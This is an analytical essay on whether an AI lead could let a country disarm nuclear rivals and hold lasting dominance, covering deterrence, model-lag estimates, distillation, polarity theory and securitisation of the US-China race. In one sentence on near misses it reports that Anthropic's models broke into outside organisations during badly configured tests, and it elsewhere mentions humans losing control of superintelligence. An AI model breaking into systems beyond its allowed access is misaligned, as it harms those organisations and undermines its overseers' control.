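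In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. A defender can't keep up if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop each $1 million missile. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the enemy's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence could win. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI.

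His numbers do not quite support this. In his example, the interceptor becomes 100 times cheaper rather than ten. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, and an enemy could still add cheap decoys. The two rocket companies whose accounts he cites spend between about half and 70 percent of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, their costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. Getting to a tenth would also require much cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale thinks this is possible, because some satellite components cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

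He proposes finding submarines with radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving boats and laser satellites that could see even stationary ones down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines, because the satellites would locate them only temporarily. Winter-Levy doubts that drones could do this. Most have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, so an attacker would need an enormous number to watch even part of the ocean.

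Physicists are also looking for signals that a submarine cannot hide. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) considers detecting a submarine's reactor from the antineutrinos it emits, tiny particles that pass through steel and water. Quieter engines would not prevent this, but the particles are hard to detect because they also pass through nearly every detector. In a Cold War analysis, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reached a rather negative conclusion about finding submarines this way in the deep ocean. The new study revisits the question because detectors have improved and more countries want missile submarines. It is about physics rather than AI, but automated researchers might find a practical method sooner, if one exists.

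### The defender's countermeasures

Fearon argues that a country facing a superintelligent rival would have many ways to keep its deterrent, even without advanced AI of its own. It could isolate its nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and encrypt their radio links with printed tables of random codes. It could also build decoys, move weapons at random, or hide submarines in a large lake such as Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

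Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a similar case for cheap countermeasures. A country can cover its roads with netting, build fake launchers, play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, or drive its real launchers faster. In a crisis, it could shoot down satellites and move its launchers while the attacker couldn't see them. Their interviewer remarked that netting would work only if AI kept failing to see through it. AI might get good at that quite soon, but it would be harder for AI to be sure it had found every launcher if the country had built hundreds of convincing fakes.

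Missile defence has a similar problem. If the United States matched the 99 percent success rate that Aschenbrenner cites from Iran's attack on Israel, two of the 200 warheads from one surviving submarine would get through on average. Defending a continent is also much harder than defending a small country, because missiles can come from any direction. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

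An enemy could also stop relying on ordinary missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Smuggled bombs would be hard to defend against, but they would be extremely dangerous for everyone, since a lost or stolen one could start a war.

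Fearon's best argument is that nobody can test a disarming strike. The strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and the attacker would have to get them right the first time against an enemy trying to deceive it. A superintelligence could run better simulations than people can, but they would still depend on assumptions about hidden weapons and secret procedures. The superintelligence's owners would have trouble telling whether its forecast was accurate or badly wrong.

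Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues, in Fearon's summary, that theoretical computer science implies no computer, however powerful, could combine sensor data well enough to make a disarming strike possible. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. An attacker needs only a solution that works against a particular enemy on a particular day, not a perfect general one. Geist's other argument seems stronger. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could be a "fog of war machine" because it can help the hiding side deceive the side looking for it.

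Some of Fearon's other points are weaker. He argues that a country can make its plans unpredictable because AI cannot predict a coin toss that a general makes in private. But a good enough sensor would find a submarine without needing to predict its route, even if the route was chosen at random. He also says he would be surprised if engineers could not make command links secure. That is a guess, and AI has been finding flaws in supposedly secure software fast enough to warrant caution about it.

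### How much time and certainty an attacker needs

Nearly every countermeasure takes time. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage and how fast the threatened country adapts. If the country adapts more slowly, its arsenal will be vulnerable at times. He and Lalwani accept that a takeoff lasting only weeks or months could change their conclusion.

Whether rivals would have time to respond also depends on the kind of breakthrough. A country that filled the oceans with sensors or built tens of thousands of interceptors could not hide the work, and its rivals would have years to respond. But American intelligence agencies already hold more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can study. If a new AI system could suddenly find China's launchers in that material, China might not know it needed to respond. Analysing existing data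 is therefore a more plausible route to a decisive lead of a few months than drones or missile defences, which factories would first have to build. It is less likely to work against submarines, because the data may not contain enough information to find them.

The attacker would still have to trust the result. Lalwani imagines officials telling an American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To order a strike, the president would have to risk several American cities on a claim that nobody could test. The president might also refuse to strike for other reasons, as American leaders did when only the United States had the bomb.

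Most academic specialists believe that if even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons survived a first strike, the result would be so terrible that destroying the other 90 percent would hardly matter. But the American government has long followed a policy of damage limitation, which assumes that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. If that assumption is right, AI could make American threats to escalate more believable and so give the United States more leverage in a crisis, even if a disarming strike were not certain to succeed. That advantage would still fall well short of the almost bloodless victory that Aschenbrenner expects.

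Even an unsuccessful attempt to escape deterrence could do harm. Nuclear forces that launch faster have more accidents, and a government that fears for its command network may let junior officers decide when to fire. It may also strike first for fear of losing its deterrent.

### Arguing from the unknown

The arguments so far concern methods that people can describe. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh wrote in 2024 that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla could list every way that another gorilla might attack without knowing what a rifle was. Likewise, countermeasures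 against drones and sensors would be no comfort if the real threat was something nobody had thought of.

Fearon's chapter, published a year after Deudney and Singh's essay, addresses this kind of argument, although not theirs in particular. He calls it "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone suggests that AI will hack the command network, he proposes disconnecting it. If they reply that AI will brainwash the officers who run it, he admits he has no answer, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems. Once the argument can assume any power that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them.

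Rendall and his co-authors object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are right that a lack of imagination is not evidence of safety. However, they worry mainly that people will lose control of AI, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that question. The virus example also does not show how likely it is that a superintelligence could disarm China, or whether it could do so in the few months before China had its own.

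A policy against a danger that may not exist can be justified if it would help in many different cases and would cost little if the danger turned out not to be real. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest two such policies for governments, searching their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit and bringing AI experts into discussions of nuclear policy. Racing to build superintelligence is much more expensive and helps only if the winner can use the new powers safely.

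If a superintelligence is so far beyond people, as the gorilla comparison suggests, that they cannot imagine how it would defeat a nuclear arsenal, they also have little reason to be confident that they could control it. Fearon says that racing to acquire such powers would not make much sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. Rendall and his co-authors think the real question would be whether humans remained in control at all. A realist who defends premise 2 by appealing to godlike powers therefore weakens premise 6, that an American lead is safer than the alternatives. To defend both, the realist would have to assume that a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure a nuclear power might devise, but not its builders' safeguards.

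## How long would a lead last, and would dominance bring security?

Premise 3 is that the leader can make its lead last. Aschenbrenner mostly assumes this, but Amodei offers a reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that in some respects came close to the best American ones at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei responded that limits on selling advanced AI chips to China mattered even more as a result. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while. That temporary lead might be "parlayed into a durable advantage".

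Amodei suggests a lead could last because of the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. The leader's AI would speed up the leader's research, while a country without such systems could move only as fast as its human researchers. He calls a durable advantage only a possibility, and says it is unclear whether a world with one leading power would last.

### When a lead grows

Suppose two countries make equal progress each month, and one is four months behind the other. At month 0, the leader's AI becomes good enough to double the pace of its research. The rival reaches the same level at month 4. If the rival's pace then doubles too, it stays four calendar months behind, but that gap now equals eight months of progress at the old pace. If the rival never speeds up, the gap keeps growing, and by month 12 it equals 16 such months. The table gives the gap in months of progress at the old pace.

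| Months after the leader speeds up | Rival speeds up at month 4 | Rival never speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 24 | 8 | 28 |

The dispute over premise 3 is largely about which of these cases is realistic. A rival that reaches the leader's old position has the knowledge to speed up, but it also needs enough chips to run its automated researchers. Amodei wants to limit China's chip supply partly so that China cannot follow the leader.

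A lead can also be very large without being permanent. With the tenfold speed-up that Aschenbrenner expects, a lag of four calendar months would equal 40 months of ordinary progress. The rival would be badly outclassed, but four months later it would have everything the leader has now. If research eventually got harder and the leader slowed down, the gap would shrink. The lead would become permanent only if the rival could not speed up, or if the leader used its few months to stop the rival with threats or force. In the second case, the feedback between AI and research would only have given the leader the opportunity.

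### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from January to late May, they took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than it. The lag rose to six months under a stricter test, which required the open model to score higher than the model it was catching up with.

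Even an estimate of six months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, but comparing models by country gives a longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI's figure seems more reliable, because the center chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones.

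Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by only 2.7 percent in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. Some of the disagreement may come from tests that are now too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but 44 percent on a private software engineering test where GPT-5.5 scored 78.

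GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's overall scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. So a lag of several months can mean a substantial difference in ability, even before any intelligence explosion.

The lag in hacking matters most for Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open model for hacking, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind on offensive hacking. But Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it helping with attacks. If these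 lags persist, a government that planned to win with a new hacking ability would have about half a year before anyone could download something similar.

Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead over China and considers two months too short for safety. The measured lead is much closer to two months than to two years. The six-month safety pause he has in mind would use up most of an eight-month lead.

### Copying, theft and computing power

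In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, considers how companies with so much less computing power might compete. He doubts they will invent better methods faster than the leaders, who have more chips for experiments and can pay researchers more.

Copying is easier than inventing, because a company that knows something is possible can concentrate on reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months. But a company that copies an idea still has to run its own training, which might take three months, and the leaders can copy ideas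 too.

Ho thinks followers gain most from distillation, which here means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this with its Claude models. Distillation does not take much data. Researchers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Ho guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

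Followers also benefit from falling costs. Amodei guesses that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about three quarters each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in about 20 months without buying new chips. He also thought that DeepSeek caught up quickly because training models to reason was new and still cheap, and that this opportunity would soon close. It has closed only slightly so far. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025, and by four months in early 2026.

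However, these lags are a poor guide to how long a secret national project's lead would last. A company can distil a rival's model only if the rival lets people use it, and a government that considered superintelligence a weapon would presumably not sell access. Ho also expects AI to speed up the leaders' research within a few years, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. This feedback, which is the one Amodei has in mind, has not yet produced a runaway lead, but AI's effect on research has so far been small.

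A secret project would still be vulnerable to theft. Aschenbrenner rejects some people's argument that China could not use stolen methods because engineers learn so much of the skill by practice. He writes that Chinese companies have already shown they can manage large training runs, and that someone could pass on the rest of the recipe "in a one-hour call". A thief who took the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not need the recipe. In the example above, this theft would close the gap overnight, however large it had become. The gap would open again if the thief had fewer chips and so could run fewer automated researchers.

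The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Without the spies, Soviet scientists would still have built a bomb, probably a year or two later. In 1948 American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A government that plans to use a lead before it runs out needs to know how long it has, and the Americans were wrong by about four years.

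### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that who has the best model, the measure assumed so far, is usually the wrong way to judge which country is ahead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies how technological revolutions changed the balance of economic power. He finds that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machinery or computers, through their whole economies than by inventing them first or dominating the newest industry.

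In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. But the United States became the leading economy, and Ding attributes this largely to how widely American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it was winning in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that Japan failed to do so because American firms in many industries made better use of computers. In both cases, he puts more emphasis on how many ordinary engineers a country trained than on how brilliant its best ones were.

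Ding thinks China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, which is partly reassuring for Americans. But China may have a cost advantage that measurements of the frontier miss. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. If Chinese firms and the Chinese army used a cheap model everywhere, while Americans used a better one in fewer places, China could gain more from AI despite being eight months behind.

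One answer to Ding is that Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote workers" would do much of the adapting themselves. Ding is also mainly explaining economic growth, and a country that could disarm its rivals within a year would not need to wait for its factories to adopt AI. So his evidence counts heavily against premise 3 if AI spreads at the pace of earlier technologies, but much less if there is an intelligence explosion.

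### Polarity and hegemony

Premise 6 is that an American lead is safer than the alternatives. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about a more general claim, that the world is more peaceful when one state is much stronger than the rest. They call the number of great powers in the international system its polarity. A unipolar world has one, a bipolar world has two, and a multipolar world has more. Amodei uses these terms when he writes that limits on chip sales will decide whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar.

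Hegemony is leadership of the international system by one state, resting on economic power, institutions and consent as well as force. After the Second World War, the United States paid for much of Western Europe's recovery through the Marshall Plan, helped to found the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and protected its allies through NATO. Many governments followed its lead because they gained from doing so. An American monopoly on superintelligence would make the world unipolar, with the United States as the only great power, but it would not by itself give other countries a reason to consent to American leadership.

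The best general argument for a single leader is hegemonic stability theory. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a leader, because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Later writers extended the idea to security. A dominant state benefits so much from order that it will pay for things everyone uses, such as safe shipping lanes. By analogy, a dominant United States might pay for the inspections and safety research that everyone needs for superintelligence to be safe.

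William Wohlforth defended American dominance more directly in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999). He argued that the American lead after the Cold War was so large, and covered so many kinds of power, that nobody could hope to win a contest for leadership, so states had little reason to fight one. He also expected the lead to last because the United States was safe behind two oceans, while any country in Europe or Asia that tried to match it would alarm its own neighbours first. His argument has held up fairly well. Waltz expected other states to balance against the United States, but no major alliance formed to do so for many years after 1991.

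Wohlforth's argument helps Aschenbrenner less than it seems to. China's neighbours fear China more than they fear the United States, partly because the United States is far away. Distance would matter much less if the United States could disable an army anywhere in the world and demanded that every other country give up its most powerful AI. Wohlforth was also describing a lead that already existed. The United States became the only superpower because the Soviet Union collapsed, and Soviet leaders did not have several years' warning that their rival was building something that would make them helpless.

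The unipolar world also did not bring peace to everyone. Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2011 that the first two decades of unipolarity made up less than 10 percent of American history but more than 25 percent of the time the country had spent at war. The United States fought much weaker opponents, such as Iraq and Serbia, which had no other great power to protect them. Superintelligence would presumably make such wars easier for the United States, so there could be more of them.

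Waltz preferred a bipolar world. Two superpowers watch each other closely and rely on their own strength, so they are less likely to misjudge each other or to follow a reckless ally into war, as Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914. He thought a unipolar world was the least durable kind, because the strongest state tends to take on too many tasks abroad and weaker states worry about what it will do later, even if it behaves well now.

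Amodei doubts that a bipolar world would stay balanced. He thinks that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and would have a larger industrial base for building weapons. He offers little evidence that China would put more of its talent into military AI, but his point about industry is serious. It also weakens the case for relying on a lead in models, since China's industrial advantage might offset that lead.

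Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, contradicts Waltz by holding that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state draws level with the dominant one, as Germany did with Britain before 1914. Kunadu, the Oxford student whose essay criticises AGI realism, uses the theory to argue against American dominance, and describes it as the idea that hegemony creates the conditions for other states to balance against the hegemon. This isn't quite right, because Organski thought that a large and secure lead kept the peace.

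The theory therefore supports Aschenbrenner if an American lead would be permanent, and counts against him if it would be temporary. If the United States dominated China for three years and China then caught up, the most dangerous period would come at the end. Kunadu argues convincingly that a lead could last only if there were a sharp jump between very capable AI and superintelligence, so that a country just short of the jump could do little. If progress is smooth, a rival with nearly superintelligent systems could already do most of the harm that Americans fear. He accepts that it would clearly be better for the United States to make such a jump before China, but thinks that signs of one would set off an all-out race.

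We can't tell from history which of these theories is right. There has been only one bipolar period and one unipolar period since 1945, and nuclear weapons may explain why there was no third world war in either.

### What the United States could not compel in the 1990s

Even a secure lead might not let the United States set rules for the rest of the world. Kunadu supports this by listing things it failed to do in the 1990s, when it was about as dominant as any country has been. The list is useful, but some examples are better than others.

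- In Somalia, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, and the last American combat troops left the following March. The United States had the power to stay but did not care enough about the outcome.
- When Russia invaded Chechnya in 1994, the American response was mild. Chechnya was legally part of Russia, however, and President Clinton wanted to support the Russian government, so he never really tried to stop the war.
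- India and Pakistan refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Clinton had put heavy pressure on Pakistan not to respond to India's tests.
- Other countries went ahead with a climate agreement that the United States refused to ratify. Kunadu calls it the "Kosovo Protocol" but means the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. American negotiators had helped to write it, so it shows that other countries could act without the United States, not that they resisted its demands.

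A nonproliferation regime for AI would have to stop other governments from acquiring weapons they badly want. The closest parallel is India and Pakistan, which were much weaker than the United States but still decided that the bomb mattered more to them than American goodwill.

The decade also had successes, which Kunadu mostly leaves out. By 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory in return for money and security assurances, through persuasion as much as power. But Russia, which had also signed the assurances to Ukraine, first broke them in 2014, so a government offered a similar deal for giving up its AI would have reason to be careful.

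An AGI realist can reply that America in the 1990s did not have a full decisive strategic advantage. With superintelligence, it might have been able to disable India's weapons without serious losses. But this would be rule by coercion, and America would have to be ready to coerce friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Kunadu worries that military threats may be the only reliable way to turn an AI lead into global safety rules. He adds that a great imbalance of power can break alliances, and cites the split between China and the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Aschenbrenner tries to avoid this by proposing to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, a plan he models on American policy towards nuclear weapons.

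### Was American nuclear leadership "shown to work"?

Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that America offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by American military power. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work".

The order of events does not fit this very well. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The United States would have given up its weapons only after the controls were in place. The plan is probably the closest historical match to the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China. Stalin refused the plan and built a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two rivals drafted together, came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. China and France, which already had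 the bomb, did not join until 1992.

Aschenbrenner's description is still partly right. American protection gave West Germany and Japan a reason not to build nuclear weapons of their own, and American pressure helped end secret programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today only nine do. American power contributed a lot to this result, but so did Soviet cooperation.

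He could also argue that Stalin refused because the American advantage in 1946 was not decisive. The United States had only around ten bombs, and the Soviet Union could expect to build its own before long. A country facing a rival's superintelligence might not be able to expect the same. But this reply relies on premise 2, that superintelligence would be decisive, rather than on evidence from nuclear history.

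Sharing the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology also caused problems. For its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium made with American heavy water in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Separating peaceful from military uses would be even harder with AI, because a system that can design medicines can probably also help design biological weapons.

### Near misses

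"Shown to work" must also mean that the world survived, and Aschenbrenner admits that surviving the Cold War took "too much luck". Kunadu cites a list of at least 22 nuclear near misses compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks. Some of these incidents came much closer to war than others.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the most relevant case for American dominance, because the United States then had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. This advantage did not prevent the crisis and may have helped cause it, since one of Khrushchev's motives for putting missiles in Cuba was to make up for Soviet weakness. The American advantage may also have helped persuade him to withdraw them, although historians disagree. During the crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By some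 accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

In September 1983, when the two arsenals were much more equal, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. If he had reported a real attack, they might have retaliated. His job was only to report attacks, and he had no authority to launch a counterattack, although Kunadu writes that he disobeyed orders by not launching one. Greater equality between the superpowers did not prevent this incident, just as American superiority had not prevented the crisis in 1962.

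The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks such incidents are normal for large organisations, whose members have limited information, follow fixed routines and sometimes protect their own departments. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes how a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a human intruder during the Cuban crisis. The guard fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that a war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

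The alarms were meant to make the bases safer, which is why Sagan doubts that adding safeguards always reduces risk. This bears on premise 6, because Aschenbrenner wants a lead to give the United States time to be careful. More time would help with mistakes made in a hurry, but it would do less about a wiring mistake that nobody has noticed. For example, Anthropic was well ahead of its Chinese rivals when its models broke into outside organisations during badly configured tests.

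Kunadu uses a simple calculation to show how small risks add up. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one in 100 years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. This result depends on assuming that the years are independent and that the risk never changes. If the risk began at 1 percent but fell by a twentieth every year as people learned from their mistakes, the chance over a century would be about 18 percent. If the true risk were equally likely to be 2 percent a year or zero, the average would still be 1 percent a year, but the chance over a century would be about 43 percent.

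He chose the 1 percent as an illustration. The world's chance of surviving the 42 years from the first Soviet nuclear test to the end of the Cold War would have been about 66 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and about 96 percent at 0.1 percent. Since survival was likely at either rate, it is weak evidence for or against his figure, and weak evidence of how safe American nuclear leadership was.

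The same calculation would apply if China led, or if neither country did. If American dominance cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to half a percent, the total risk over a century would fall from 63 to 39 percent, a large improvement but still a very serious risk. To defend premise 6, an AGI realist has to argue that American dominance would lower the yearly risk enough to make up for any extra danger in the years spent getting there.

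## How AI came to be treated as a security threat, and whether China is racing

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who developed securitisation theory, argued that an issue becomes a security matter when people accept that it is one. Aschenbrenner instead writes as though superintelligence were a national security matter simply because of what it could do. On their view, how Americans came to see AI as a struggle with China for survival is a separate question from whether China is in fact racing to build superintelligence (premise 4).

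### Securitisation

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. A speaker with some authority presents the issue as a danger to the survival of something valued, usually a country. If the people whose consent matters agree, a government can do things that would normally be unacceptable, such as detaining suspects without trial. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes the 1998 book's description of securitisation as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

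The audience can also reject the claim that something is a security threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American officials who call Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware a security threat. European companies that have had good experiences with the hardware may not believe them.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post by Deogin that applies the theory to AI, gives an example with two countries. If country A built a coal power plant near the border and the pollution killed ten people a year in country B, almost nobody would expect B to bomb the plant. If A fired a missile that killed five people, B might well bomb the launch site. So the number of deaths doesn't settle what counts as a security matter. But the example doesn't show that convention alone settles it, because a missile, unlike pollution, is evidence that A is willing to kill more people on purpose.

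*Situational Awareness* contains every element of the theory.

| Element | What it means | In *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Someone the audience will listen to | Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher |
| Valued object | What has to survive | The United States and the "free world" |
| Existential threat | What endangers it | China, or another dictatorship, with superintelligence |
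| Exceptional measures | What the threat justifies | A government AGI project with much tighter secrecy |
| Audience | The people whose acceptance makes the measures possible | American officials, and the researchers who would join the project |

The speaker is the weakest element here. Deogin concedes that Aschenbrenner was "essentially a 23 year old with an investment firm", and that The Economist ran an article about his essays without naming him. Deogin thinks Aschenbrenner could still matter, because groups of experts helped persuade governments that the ozone hole and nuclear winter were serious, and people close to the AI safety movement already hold influential jobs.

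Deogin also counts words in the essays, finding 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone. This is a crude measure, since Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade people who work in national security, and one of his three tenets is about not losing control. His description of his own fears is better evidence. He is less afraid of the intelligence explosion itself than of China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before it, which is the scenario he says most keeps him up at night.

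Governments can also treat something as a security matter without naming an enemy. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded the themes in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and news media, including Aschenbrenner's essays. They distinguish the language of threat, which names an adversary and demands urgent action, from the language of risk, which describes possible harms with many causes and calls for monitoring and safety margins. The adversary theme appeared alongside militarisation 18 times but alongside regulation only once. Risk appeared about three times as often as threat and was the dominant theme in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. American officials had evidently not all adopted Aschenbrenner's language of threat by the time he wrote.

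Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the language of risk leads to more lasting and cooperative policies. That seems plausible, but a study of wording can't show which policies work better.

### How the race story reached Washington

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was just using the claim as a sales pitch.

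The first major policy came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The influence of particular people and organisations on the controls is fairly well documented. Eric Schmidt's national commission on AI had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment the year before. One of its commissioners, Jason Matheny, then worked on technology policy at the White House. WIRED reporting cited by Transformer traces the controls to Matheny and a few colleagues, including Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. The group had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and in government.

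Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, too late to have caused any of this. His influence on what came afterwards is harder to establish. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This closely resembles the government project Aschenbrenner had predicted five months earlier. But Altman had already used the Manhattan Project comparison in 2017, and in 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The commissioners may have read Aschenbrenner, or they may have heard the same ideas from the same people he had.

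On the day the commission reported, the journalist Garrison Lovely called its evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The strength of that evidence matters more than where the idea came from. The commission exists to find threats from China, so if it had little direct evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, that counts somewhat against there being one.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that policymakers and most think tanks in Washington have since adopted a zero-sum, winner-takes-all view of AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America explains this more cynically, saying that officials can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

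The Trump administration uses the language of winning even more freely. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had the slogan "Winning the Race" on its cover. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump insisted that America was leading China "and all others" and would continue to lead.

The administration's actions fit this language less well. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of H20 chips to China, which angered security experts in Washington, and it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and his co-authors take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. A government that believed a Chinese superintelligence would threaten its survival would be unlikely to sell China the hardware to train one. The sales are consistent with the view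 of officials like David Sacks, who see AI as a contest for market share. The administration has thus adopted Aschenbrenner's conclusion that America must win, but apparently not because it shares his fear of a Chinese superintelligence.

### Who gains from the story

Many of those who warn about a Chinese lead make money from the warning. The military contractor Palantir and the data company Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Between 2021 and 2024, the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and that Scale won one for $249 million. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres, which would all benefit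 from the construction he recommends.

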